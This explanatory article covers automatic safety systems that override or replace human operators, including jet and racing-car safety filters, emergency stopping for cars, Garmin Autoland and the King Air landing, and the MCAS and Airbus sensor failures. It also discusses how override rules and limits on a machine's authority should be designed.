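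This avoids the flaw in plain averaging. A mixture of the two commands may still steer the machine towards danger, but as the margin shrinks, the backup's weight grows, reaching 100 per cent while the backup can still work. The method also takes less computing than finding the smallest change, which is useful for a complicated machine such as an aircraft.

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. It took the jet away from forbidden airspace without changing its height, so it worked for both kinds of limit. A level turn subjects the pilot to 2 g at a 60-degree bank and 3.9 g at 75 degrees. To keep the force between 0.2 and 4 g, Guardrails simply blocked commands outside that range.

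In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700. The jet stayed between them, and λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned back from the ceiling, λ quickly fell to zero.

In another test, the pilot flew straight at the edge of forbidden airspace. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the edge. For about 25 seconds the pilot commanded aggressive rolls towards the forbidden side, but λ was close to 1 and the jet held its course. The last test combined the airspace boundary, the floor and the g-limits. The pilot repeatedly tried to break them over ten minutes, but the jet stayed in its airspace and above the floor.

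Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 scenarios, but the measured force exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. They had modelled the controls as responding with a simple delay, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way. A stricter limit on the commands would have allowed for the difference.

The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because λ kept rising and falling. Making λ rise more steeply near the limit would reduce the bobbing but take away some of the pilot's control, which the team considered a high priority to preserve. Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the floor, which could annoy a pilot who has a reason to fly low.

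The model treated the jet as a point and left out wind and changes in airspeed, although the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. The backup turn was designed for an upright jet. This version of Guardrails therefore can't replace Auto GCAS, which can roll an inverted jet level before pulling up.

### The Princeton and Toyota racing study

Racing against another car involves too many variables for engineers to calculate the value function V exactly. Even advanced methods typically handle no more than six, according to *Safety with Agency*, a 2025 study by Oh, Lidard and colleagues at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute. Their filter uses 133 numbers, including the car's speed, the slip angles of its tyres (which indicate grip), the bends ahead and the position of the nearest opponent. They trained a neural network to estimate V by trial and error in Assetto Corsa, a realistic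 racing simulator.

Training took more than three weeks. A car that drives well rarely gets into trouble, so the researchers put it in danger, for example by holding the throttle open where it should have been braking. The network learned to estimate Q(x, u), the smallest future margin if the car in state x carries out command u now and does its best afterwards. A second network learned the best emergency command to use as the backup.

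The filter accepts a command only if

Q(x, u) ≥ rV(x)

where r is the share of the margin that must remain after one step. (The paper uses γ for this share, but a larger value makes the filter stricter, the reverse of γ in the car example.) The researchers chose r = 0.7 after trying the system themselves. With 30 steps a second, this lets the margin almost vanish within half a second, so the filter still gives drivers a lot of freedom.

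They tested it with 83 people on a simulated Silverstone circuit, using a real steering wheel and pedals. The average participant had driven a car but had never raced. Everyone drove for five minutes without help before and after a ten-minute session. In that session, 29 people had the new filter, 29 had a last-moment filter that switched to the backup when V reached zero, and 25 had no help. The researchers told everyone they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting it would not explain a difference between the groups. Arrows on the screen showed how either filter was changing the driver's commands.

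The table gives the new filter's results in the middle session. "No clear difference" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Compared with no help | Compared with the last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Fewer incidents | No clear difference |
| Collisions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| All failures | Fewer, close to zero | No clear difference |
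| Time spent intervening | Not applicable | 30.3% against 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's command | Not applicable | 0.184 against 0.305 |
| Drivers' sense of control | No clear difference | Stronger |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | No clear difference | Less |
| Drivers' rating of smoothness | No clear difference | Higher |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

Drivers felt more in control with the new filter than with the last-moment filter, even though the new one intervened for about 50% more time. A designer who only minimised intervention time would therefore have chosen the wrong filter. The size of each correction seems to matter more than the total time spent intervening, at least when drivers can see what the system is doing.

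Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise the driver's sense of control compared with no help. The evidence for this is weaker, because people driving without help rated their sense of control highest on average, and a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of 25 to 29. The comparison of comfort is also limited, because the simulator did not move and nobody felt the jerks. The researchers had not trained the backup network to drive smoothly, so some of the last-moment filter's roughness may come from that network rather than from switching itself.

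The collision result also needs careful interpretation. The researchers did not train the filter against an opponent trying to cause a crash, because the safest response would have been never to overtake. A collision count alone would also understate the danger of driving without help, because some drivers avoided hitting the opponent but went off the track.

People may also differ in how much help they want. In a robot-arm study, *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), one group of participants preferred no assistance and another preferred assistance with a barrier function. Participants had mixed reactions to other forms of shared control, and reported less control when the assistance didn't match what they intended.

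### What is lost when the value function is learned

Oh and colleagues prove that the exact value function satisfies the barrier rule. Their network only approximates that function, and they say the guarantee depends on whether the learned function is valid, which they did not set out to prove. *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, a Princeton article on the study by d'Oleire Uquillas, claims more than the study supports when it describes the learned function as a valid barrier that lets drivers skim the edge "but never cross it".

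In practice, the network overrated some dangerous commands, so the filter was not safe enough when it searched all possible commands for the one closest to the driver's. The researchers therefore limited the search to 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the backup. The finished filter averages the two commands and tests each average before using it.

This repair can lead to a larger correction than necessary. Suppose the startled driver steers left around the lorry, but not quite far enough, while the backup steers right. The smallest safe change would be to steer slightly further left, but no mixture of the two commands can produce that. The filter could therefore swing the car to the right, even though the driver's steering was nearly correct.

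The near-zero failure rate comes from 29 people driving for ten minutes each on one track in ideal weather. That total of less than five hours is far too little to reveal rare errors. Engineers could estimate the network's error rate from many more tests, or check its commands against a model of the car while it runs. The second method requires an accurate model, which learning was meant to make unnecessary.

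## Choosing a safe state and reaching it

A safety filter keeps a machine out of danger while somebody is still operating it. When nobody can operate it, the machine has to end the journey itself. In a road vehicle, engineers call the automatic manoeuvre that does this a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. The term means only the least risk available, because a stationary car is safe in some places but a serious hazard in others.

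### Lane, shoulder or refuge

If a car stops in a motorway lane and stays there for ten minutes, most of the collision risk comes after it has stopped, because stopping takes only ten seconds or so. In a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 vehicles would approach it from behind in those ten minutes. If one driver in 10,000 would fail to avoid it, the chance of a collision is about 2 per cent. If the rate is one in 1,000, perhaps because it is dark or the car is just beyond a bend, the chance is 18 per cent. These failure rates are invented. In heavy traffic, a queue would soon form behind the car, and the danger would move to the back of the queue.

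| Stopping place | What the machine must do | Main risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane | Follow the lane and slow down gradually | Traffic arriving from behind |
| On the shoulder | Find a shoulder that is wide enough and empty, and cross any lanes in between | A collision while changing lanes; passing vehicles that drift out of their lane |
| At a chosen refuge, such as a lay-by or service area | Plan a route and drive it, perhaps for several minutes | A driving error on the way; later medical help |

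A car heading for the shoulder should usually change lanes before it slows down. If it has already slowed to 15 m/s and traffic in the next lane is moving at 30 m/s, a vehicle 60 metres behind in that lane will draw level in four seconds, which is roughly how long a lane change takes. If the car were still moving at the speed of the surrounding traffic, the gap would hardly close. However, changing lanes first keeps the car at motorway speed for longer, with nobody able to correct its mistakes.

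Driving to a refuge 5 kilometres away at 80 km/h takes nearly four minutes. That delay does not harm a sleeping driver, but a driver in cardiac arrest becomes much less likely to survive with every minute without resuscitation. The car usually cannot tell the two apart. If a passenger can help or an ambulance is already on its way, stopping at the nearest tolerable place is better than driving on to the best one.

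Bridges, tunnels and roadworks often have no shoulder, so a car that can pull over also needs to be able to stop in its lane as a backup.

### Stationary cars on two US freeways

In October 2025, two drivers died in Teslas that were stationary in live freeway lanes. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes the first crash, on Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9.25 p.m. on 6 October. A Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of a 65 mph road. An approaching lorry tried to avoid it but clipped its rear, hit a guardrail and overturned. The impact pushed the Tesla off the road and into the side of a second lorry. In the other crash, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October in Mesa, Arizona, a pickup truck struck the whole rear of a stationary Model 3 (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

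Tesla reported to the US road safety regulator that driver assistance was engaged in both cars and that both were stationary, but it redacted its account of what happened. Florida police could not explain why the first car had stopped. According to Electrek, the car may have braked for an obstacle that was not there, or the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car still. The reporting rule covers any assistance system engaged within 30 seconds of impact, so Tesla's report does not establish what stopped either car.

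These crashes therefore don't count as failed takeovers, but they are relevant because a car that deliberately stops in its lane for an unconscious driver ends up in the same position. Both happened at night, when there is less traffic but drivers are less likely to see a stationary car in time.

Some Subaru models already stop in their lane if the driver loses consciousness. On 18 October 2026 the company demonstrated a test vehicle that leaves the lane and stops at the roadside instead, according to News On Japan's *Subaru Unveils Advanced Driver Assistance System*. Subaru plans to sell cars with this ability by the end of the decade.

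The Cybertruck that pulled over for its unconscious driver in February 2026 was already using Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature, according to the OECD. The software only had to recognise that the driver was no longer supervising and find somewhere to stop. In a car driven by hand, the same rescue would require the sensing and software to run in the background, ready to take over.

### UN and Japanese rules

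Three UN regulations deal with drivers who do not respond. The EU, Britain and Japan apply UN vehicle regulations, but the United States does not.

Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems, which the person need not supervise. If the person does not respond to a takeover request, the system must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It then switches on the hazard lights and stops the car, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The first version of the regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes, which a car needs to stop outside its own lane.

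At 130 km/h, the car travels 360 metres during the ten-second wait and at least another 160 while braking. Gentle braking protects the people behind. In the earlier example of two cars 30 metres apart at 30 m/s, both braked at 8 m/s² and crashed because the driver behind took 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at only 4 m/s², the gap never falls below about 20 metres.

Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise. These systems must escalate their warnings to a disengaged driver and, if the driver does not respond, bring the car to a stop. Popa reports that the Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving under this regulation in April 2026.

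Regulation 79, on steering equipment, comes closest to describing a guardian system. It allows manufacturers to fit a "risk mitigation function", which may steer the car to a stop once the system has confirmed that the driver is unresponsive. The car can stop on a hard shoulder, in a lay-by or in the lane it is already in.

Japan's transport ministry published guidelines for emergency stop systems in 2016 and extended them in 2018 to systems that pull the vehicle over to the shoulder. The guidelines also accept simpler systems that stop within the lane or only brake. The driver, or a passenger on a bus, can trigger the stop with a button, or the vehicle can start it automatically when it detects that the driver has collapsed.

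Accepting the simplest design lets manufacturers equip vehicles that have no automatic steering, but the design works badly on bends. A vehicle that brakes from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² needs 112 metres to stop. If it travels straight ahead on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it stops about 6 metres from where the lane would have taken it, or nearly two lane widths. On a motorway, that could put it in another lane or through the barrier.

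### How Garmin Autoland works

An aircraft cannot pull over and stop, so a system that takes control from its pilot has to land it. In October 1999, a Learjet lost cabin pressure over the United States and its pilots stopped answering the radio. It flew on for nearly four hours before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes this crash as the direct inspiration for Garmin's Autoland. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the system in 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft carried it by October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026).

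**Activation.** Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes two ways it can also start by itself. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the system steadies it and checks whether the pilot responds. If the cabin loses pressure, a function called Emergency Descent Mode first takes the aircraft down to thicker air, where an unconscious pilot may recover, and the system then makes the same check. In both cases, Autoland takes over if nobody responds.

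A delay before the system starts to manoeuvre gives people time to cancel a false activation. The delay is up to ten seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic activation, according to *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA). In September 2024, an unidentified object struck a Cirrus jet on approach to Austin, Texas. Autoland activated twice, for ten seconds each time, and the pilot landed the jet himself.

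Autoland sets the aircraft's transponder to 7700, the emergency code, and broadcasts a Mayday call in a synthetic voice on both the pilot's last selected frequency and 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency. Unless terrain is close, the aircraft then flies straight and level for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. A second message gives the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes until landing.

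**Choice of airport.** The software considers airports within 200 nautical miles. It compares weather, wind, terrain, fuel and the length and surface of the runways, and prefers airports with a control tower. According to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*, the runway must also have a GPS approach that guides the aircraft sideways and vertically. The aircraft's manufacturer can set the runway and weather limits, according to AOPA's *Hands off*. The system may change its destination if the weather worsens.

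Autoland does not check notices of closed or shortened runways, and it cannot detect a snowplough on the runway it has chosen. It favours airports with a control tower, which helps because controllers can clear the runway. At an airport without a tower, safety depends on whether people nearby hear its broadcasts.

**Approach and landing.** If the aircraft arrives too high, it circles down in a holding pattern near the start of the final approach. It lowers the landing gear and flaps, follows the GPS approach and raises its nose just before touchdown. It then keeps to the centreline, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Garmin's engineers found crosswinds particularly difficult. Phil Straub, who heads the company's aviation division, told The Air Current that pilots compensate for them intuitively, in ways that are hard to program.

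Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, so it would continue towards the runway even if another aircraft had just entered it. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight on and does not attempt to land until the signal returns.

The aircraft stays where it stopped on the runway and keeps broadcasting that a disabled aircraft is there. It blocks the runway much as a stopped car blocks a lane, but controllers can hold or divert other aircraft, whereas drivers behind a stopped car have only its hazard lights to warn them.

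### Making room for Autoland

Controllers cannot redirect an aircraft that Autoland is flying. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to US controllers, warned that their calls might go unanswered. Sources conflict on whether the aircraft can avoid other traffic. The FAA overview, which covers the first three aircraft types certified, states that Autoland has no link to the standard collision-avoidance equipment, but IFATCA reports that aircraft can follow that equipment's instructions. Later installations may differ from the first ones.

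IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, supports automatic emergency systems because they are likely to save lives, but objects that no international standard governs their behaviour. If an Airbus A350 loses cabin pressure and its crew does not react within 15 seconds of an alert, it begins a rapid descent. If it is following its flight plan, it also moves about three nautical miles to the right of its route. Some Dassault jets turn 90 degrees left and descend to 15,000 feet. Both systems aim for an altitude where the crew can recover, and both leave the landing to the crew. A controller who expects one manoeuvre when the aircraft makes the other could send traffic into its path.

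The broadcasts may also not reach the people who need them. Autoland soon switches most of its messages to the emergency frequency, which controllers in many places do not monitor and sometimes cannot receive.

The European research project SOLO has been working out how air traffic controllers should handle an airliner that lands itself after its only pilot collapses. In simulations, Germany's air traffic control company stopped other landings once the aircraft was 25 nautical miles from the runway, while a Spanish research centre suggested 50. At an average speed of 150 knots, those distances would close the runway for 10 or 20 minutes before the aircraft arrived. The controllers' federation IFATCA considered the simulations unrealistically "perfect", because real controllers would be busier and would not expect the emergency.

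### The King Air landing of 20 December 2025

The two pilots aboard were conscious throughout Autoland's first complete emergency landing. Their aircraft, a Beechcraft King Air B200 built in 1984, had received the system earlier in 2025. Buffalo River Aviation, a charter company, was moving the aircraft without passengers, and it took off from Aspen, Colorado, at 1.43 p.m.

As the King Air climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. According to the company, Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically when the cabin air became too thin, and the system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* reconstructs the flight from tracking data and radio recordings. At 2.05 p.m. the aircraft was level at 18,000 feet over high ground, about 25 nautical miles from the airport.

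The pilots chose to leave Autoland on. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the company's reasons, which included cloud, mountains, ice forming on the aircraft and an unexplained loss of pressure. The company also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems, and said the pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

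Meanwhile, the synthetic voice was announcing "pilot incapacitation" to everyone on the frequency. One message gave the aircraft's position as two miles south of the airport, with 19 minutes to landing on runway 30R. Another pilot in the area heard a man report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. The crew could not reach the tower because changing frequency would have meant cancelling Autoland, so the tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio. About a minute before it landed, the controller told anyone on board who could hear that the aircraft was cleared to use any runway.

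The King Air circled down southeast of the airport, landed at about 2.20 p.m. and stopped on the runway. Fire service video shows two people who had climbed out while the propellers were still turning slowly. Nobody needed treatment. Controllers expected the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes. The aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day.

The message about incapacitation was false. The system sent it automatically on activation, which showed only that the cabin had lost pressure and that nobody had cancelled. A message such as "Autoland active, crew condition unknown" would have been accurate and just as urgent. It would have been better still to let the pilots report that they were conscious without cancelling the landing. The Air Current reports that Garmin had given less thought to what a conscious pilot would want because it expected passengers to use the system.

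That expectation also shaped how reliable Autoland had to be. Airliners that land themselves in fog carry two or three of each critical instrument, and their makers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Straub argued that this standard would keep Autoland out of small aircraft, and that it was unnecessary because an aircraft that has lost its pilots will probably crash without Autoland. Regulators generally agreed, and the King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

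The argument holds for an unconscious crew but not for a healthy one. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland crashed once in every thousand landings. Passengers with no pilot should gladly accept that risk. Two fit pilots with working oxygen would probably do better flying the aircraft themselves, although ice, mountains and an unknown fault reduce their advantage. If their oxygen had then failed, though, Autoland would already have been flying the aircraft.

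A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* wrote that the system kept the aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes to cross a mountain range, when turning west towards lower ground would have let it descend almost at once. He thought the software was choosing an airport without allowing for the lack of cabin pressure. This is one person's reading of the flight path, and Denver may have been the better choice for other reasons, such as the weather. But an unconscious crew without masks would have spent those ten minutes in thin air, so investigators should check his claim.

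The FAA said it was investigating, and the headline of AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* also mentions the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026. In AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), a Garmin spokeswoman said the system "performed as expected" and the company was learning from the event. The public record therefore consists mainly of the operator's account of the crew's decisions and the manufacturer's assessment of the system. In October 2026, Daleo still counted this as the only recorded real-world activation, and one landing with two pilots ready to step in cannot establish a failure rate.

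### When switching off is not enough

A car or an aircraft can shut down once it has reached a good stopping place, but a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. Its protection system can override the operators and end the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods. The radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay, however, and at first it releases 6 or 7 per cent of the heat that the reactor produced at full power.

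A few hours after shutdown, a reactor's decay heat is roughly 1 per cent of its full thermal power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away about 48 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and all three cores melted. A reactor is in a safe state only when it is both shut down and cooled, so pumps or natural circulation must keep removing heat long after a successful takeover.

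An insulin pump can kill its wearer either by delivering too much insulin or by withholding it. Too much insulin lowers blood glucose and can leave the wearer unconscious and unable to stop the pump, so some pumps suspend delivery when a sensor detects low glucose. Suspending delivery helps only gradually, because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, and the wearer may still need sugar.

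The pump cannot stay off indefinitely either, because most pump users take no long-acting insulin and can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, after several hours without delivery. An early version of this feature, from the manufacturer Medtronic, suspended insulin for at most two hours if the wearer did not respond, then resumed delivery. This limit also reduced the harm from false activations, because a sensor that wrongly reported low glucose could not stop insulin all night in a single suspension.

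## Settling who prevails, and giving control back

A takeover system needs a rule for what happens when the operator resists it. Letting the operator cancel at any time means that panic or a slip of the foot can defeat the protection during an emergency, but ruling out cancellation leaves nobody on board able to stop a faulty machine. Designers who worry about hostile pilots lean towards ruling it out. Most operators mean well, though, and for them the choice depends on whether the person or the machine is more likely to be wrong.

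### Three override rules

The most permissive rule lets any operator input cancel the system. In a Tesla, for example, pressing the brake pedal cancels cruise control. This works for a convenience feature, because a driver who switches it off by accident loses little, but it is a poor rule for a guardian system, because a frightened driver will nearly always press or turn something and so cancel it.

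A stricter rule accepts only a strong or unusual input. Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a chapter of the Model S manual, lists three driver actions that stop automatic emergency braking: turning the wheel sharply, accelerating hard, and pressing and then releasing the brake. Releasing the brake is better evidence than pressing it that the driver wants the braking to stop, since a driver who still expects a crash will probably keep pressing.

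Under the strictest rule, no force on the ordinary controls can overcome the machine's limit. Designers can relax this rule by adding a separate cancel control. For example, F-16 pilots can interrupt Auto GCAS with a paddle switch on the stick, so pulling back in alarm does not cancel it.

How much weight an override deserves depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car brakes automatically 5,000 times and 100 of those activations are false. Drivers override half of the false ones, and in 1 per cent of the 4,900 justified ones they floor the accelerator by mistake. That makes 50 correct overrides and 49 mistaken ones, so only about half of the overrides are correct. If 500 of the 5,000 activations were false, there would be 250 correct overrides and 45 mistaken ones, and about 85 per cent would be correct. A strict rule on overrides therefore makes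 more sense as the machine improves. It also makes more sense for braking than for steering, because needless braking usually does far less harm than the crash that a mistaken override allows.

### Airbus and Boeing

Airliners have used both of the stricter rules for decades. Flight-envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within the speeds, angles and forces it can safely withstand. Airbus introduced it on the A320 in 1988 with absolute limits. In normal operation, pilots cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, raise the nose more than 30 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, however hard they move the sidestick. The software also keeps the aircraft below the angle at which its wings stall.

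Boeing chose limits that resist the pilot, who can override them by pushing or pulling hard enough. On the 777, which entered service in 1995, the control wheel pushes back when the bank passes about 35 degrees, and the column becomes heavier as the aircraft nears a stall. The pilot can also disconnect the main flight computers with an overhead switch.

The argument for the Airbus rule is that it lets a pilot react quickly. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest safe climb, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. After an A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted that the protection let the captain pull the stick fully back without risk of stalling.

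Defenders of Boeing's rule can cite a China Airlines 747 that rolled out of control over the Pacific in 1985 and fell about 30,000 feet. The pilots pulled out at around 5 g. The aircraft was badly damaged, but everyone survived. Airbus's limit of 2.5 g might have left them too little height to recover. But a hard limit on bank would probably have prevented the roll, so the case supports either side. Accident rates don't show which rule is safer, because modern Boeing and Airbus airliners crash too rarely and for too many different reasons.

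Both rules assume that the software has correct information about the aircraft. The worst failures came when it did not.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to address one handling problem in the 737 MAX. The aircraft has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is high, the engine casings produce lift that tips it up further, so the control column becomes lighter to pull, but certification rules require it to get heavier. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, in conditions that airline pilots would rarely meet.

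MCAS detected those conditions from the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing's first version acted only if the g reading was also high, and it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended the system to low speeds, it removed the g requirement and raised the movement to 2.5 degrees, about half of the tail's nose-down travel.

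That limit applied to each activation, not to the total. A pilot could move the tail back with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after he released them, MCAS started again. If he removed only 2 degrees of every 2.5, after five activations the tail would be 2.5 degrees out of position, the same as after one uncorrected activation.

Boeing had also removed a natural way to override MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupted automatic nose-down movement of the tail. MCAS bypassed this cut-off because Boeing designed it for moments when the pilot would be pulling back. Two switches between the pilots still cut power to the tail's motor. The crew then had to move the tail with a hand-cranked wheel. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it expected crews to treat any MCAS fault as an ordinary runaway of the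 tail motor.

On 28 October 2018 a wrongly calibrated sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-off switches and landed safely. The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

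Boeing and the US regulator then reminded pilots about the switches. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew used the switches, but the engines were still near take-off thrust and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel by hand. The flight data suggest they switched the motor back on for help turning it. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed 157 people.

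The redesigned MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it limits how far it moves the tail so that the pilot can always hold the nose up with the control column alone. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

### Qantas flight 72

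Extra sensors alone would not have been enough. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose dropped sharply without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost 650 feet, and unbelted people were thrown against the ceiling. A smaller drop followed a few minutes later. Of the 315 people aboard, 119 were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain had pulled back on his sidestick at once but reported that the aircraft did not respond at first.

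The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the drops to one of three air data units. The unit had begun to send brief, false spikes showing a very high angle of attack. The flight computers were designed to ignore a spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds. When a second spike arrived just as that period ended, the software treated it as real, and the stall protection pushed the nose down. Airbus rewrote the software, although investigators knew of no other case in which this flaw had pitched an aircraft down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

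Voting among three sensors can also reject the correct one. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa A321 froze at nearly the same position during a climb from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third vane, which was correct, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent, and they ended the fault by switching off one of the air data units. A month later, the European regulator issued an emergency procedure for this situation, in which the crew switches off two of the three units so that the computers treat their data as unreliable and drop the protection. A crew that knows the procedure can therefore remove even the "absolute" Airbus limits.

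### Limits on the machine's authority

These cases support three design rules. One is that the machine should compare independent measurements before it overrules anyone, and designers should decide in advance what happens when those measurements disagree. When two sensors disagree, the system can tell that there is a fault but not which sensor is wrong. MCAS should then switch off, because a 737 MAX is still easy to fly without it. A system that is landing an aircraft for an unconscious pilot can't switch off, so it needs enough independent sources to keep working after one fails.

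Designers should also limit the machine's total authority across interventions, not only its authority in each one. Limiting strength is often impractical, because a rescue may need all the force the brakes or wings can deliver, but limiting duration or repetition leaves that force available. Auto GCAS pulls 5 g, far more than any fault in MCAS could demand, but only until the jet is climbing clear. A car could be allowed to brake at full force once, but need stronger evidence to brake again if the driver cancelled the first intervention and the car hit nothing.

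The remaining rule is that operators must know how to disconnect the automatic system, and disconnecting it must leave them with something they can control. Lion Air's second crew had never been told that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches but then could not turn the trim wheel. A disconnect procedure therefore has to work in the conditions the fault creates, such as high speed and a nose already pointing down.

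Cars need the same rule, but drivers get no simulator training, so the action that disconnects the system has to be one they will try unprompted. When a car does something alarming, most people will turn the wheel or stamp on a pedal.

### The wrong pedal

Pressing a pedal hard is a poor guide to a driver's intent, because people sometimes press the wrong one. A driver who means to brake but hits the accelerator feels the car speed up, concludes that the brakes are failing, and presses harder. If a strong input cancels the system's intervention, the system will treat this mistake as a deliberate override.

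A crash in Texas shows how little one can infer from the position of the accelerator pedal. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy went straight through the junction at the end of a residential street and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised driving feature, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, on a dry road in daylight.

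The NTSB's report gives no reason for the driver's action and no probable cause. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out. It also says the NTSB blamed the driver, which overstates the agency's position. The police report noted that he was not drunk, and Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that the pedal was still down after the impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, according to the local news site Covering Katy, but the charge does not establish what caused the crash.

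A driver may hold a pedal to the floor because he wants to go fast, because he thinks he is braking, or because he is unconscious and his leg is resting on it, as the Waterfall train driver's legs rested on his pedal. If an override rule treats full acceleration as a decision, the system yields to the driver in all three cases.

Cars could borrow from the train devices that require a release as well as a press. A car could ignore an accelerator that was already down when the danger arose, sound a warning, and let the driver override it only by lifting off and pressing again. The driver fleeing a wildfire could do this in a second. Someone who has pressed the wrong pedal probably wouldn't, but some people pump a pedal that isn't working, which would trigger the override. The car would therefore still need to block the accelerator when it is about to hit a house at 70 mph.

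Existing systems mostly favour the driver. According to Tesla's manual, a car with the lane-keeping feature Autosteer active will not brake for obstacles while the driver is pressing the accelerator. Obstacle-Aware Acceleration cuts the motor's power when something is directly in the way, but it works only below 10 mph, and in the manual's example the car still hits a garage door, though with less force. Tesla's cars have intervened more strongly in some cases. Teslarati quotes Elluswamy presenting videos in which cars detected that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, cut the acceleration and braked, including one car that was heading into a river.

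### Japan's rule on pedal error

Japan has treated pedal error as a public problem since April 2019, when an 87-year-old driver killed a woman and her three-year-old daughter in Tokyo's Ikebukuro district. He blamed the car, but a court found that he had kept his foot on the accelerator, mistaking it for the brake.

UN Regulation 175, which took effect in 2025, sets a standard for what it calls acceleration control for pedal error. In the test, a car stands still 1 metre and then 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator to the floor. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 per cent slower than it would without the system. Japan will require this of new models of automatic passenger cars from September 2028, and of imported models a year later.

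The speeds are low because the distances are short. A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² over 1.5 metres reaches √(2 × 3 × 1.5) = 3 m/s, or 10.8 km/h. A 30 per cent cut brings that down to 7.6 km/h. A powerful electric car accelerating at 5 m/s² would reach 13.9 km/h and would need a 42 per cent cut to meet the 8 km/h limit.

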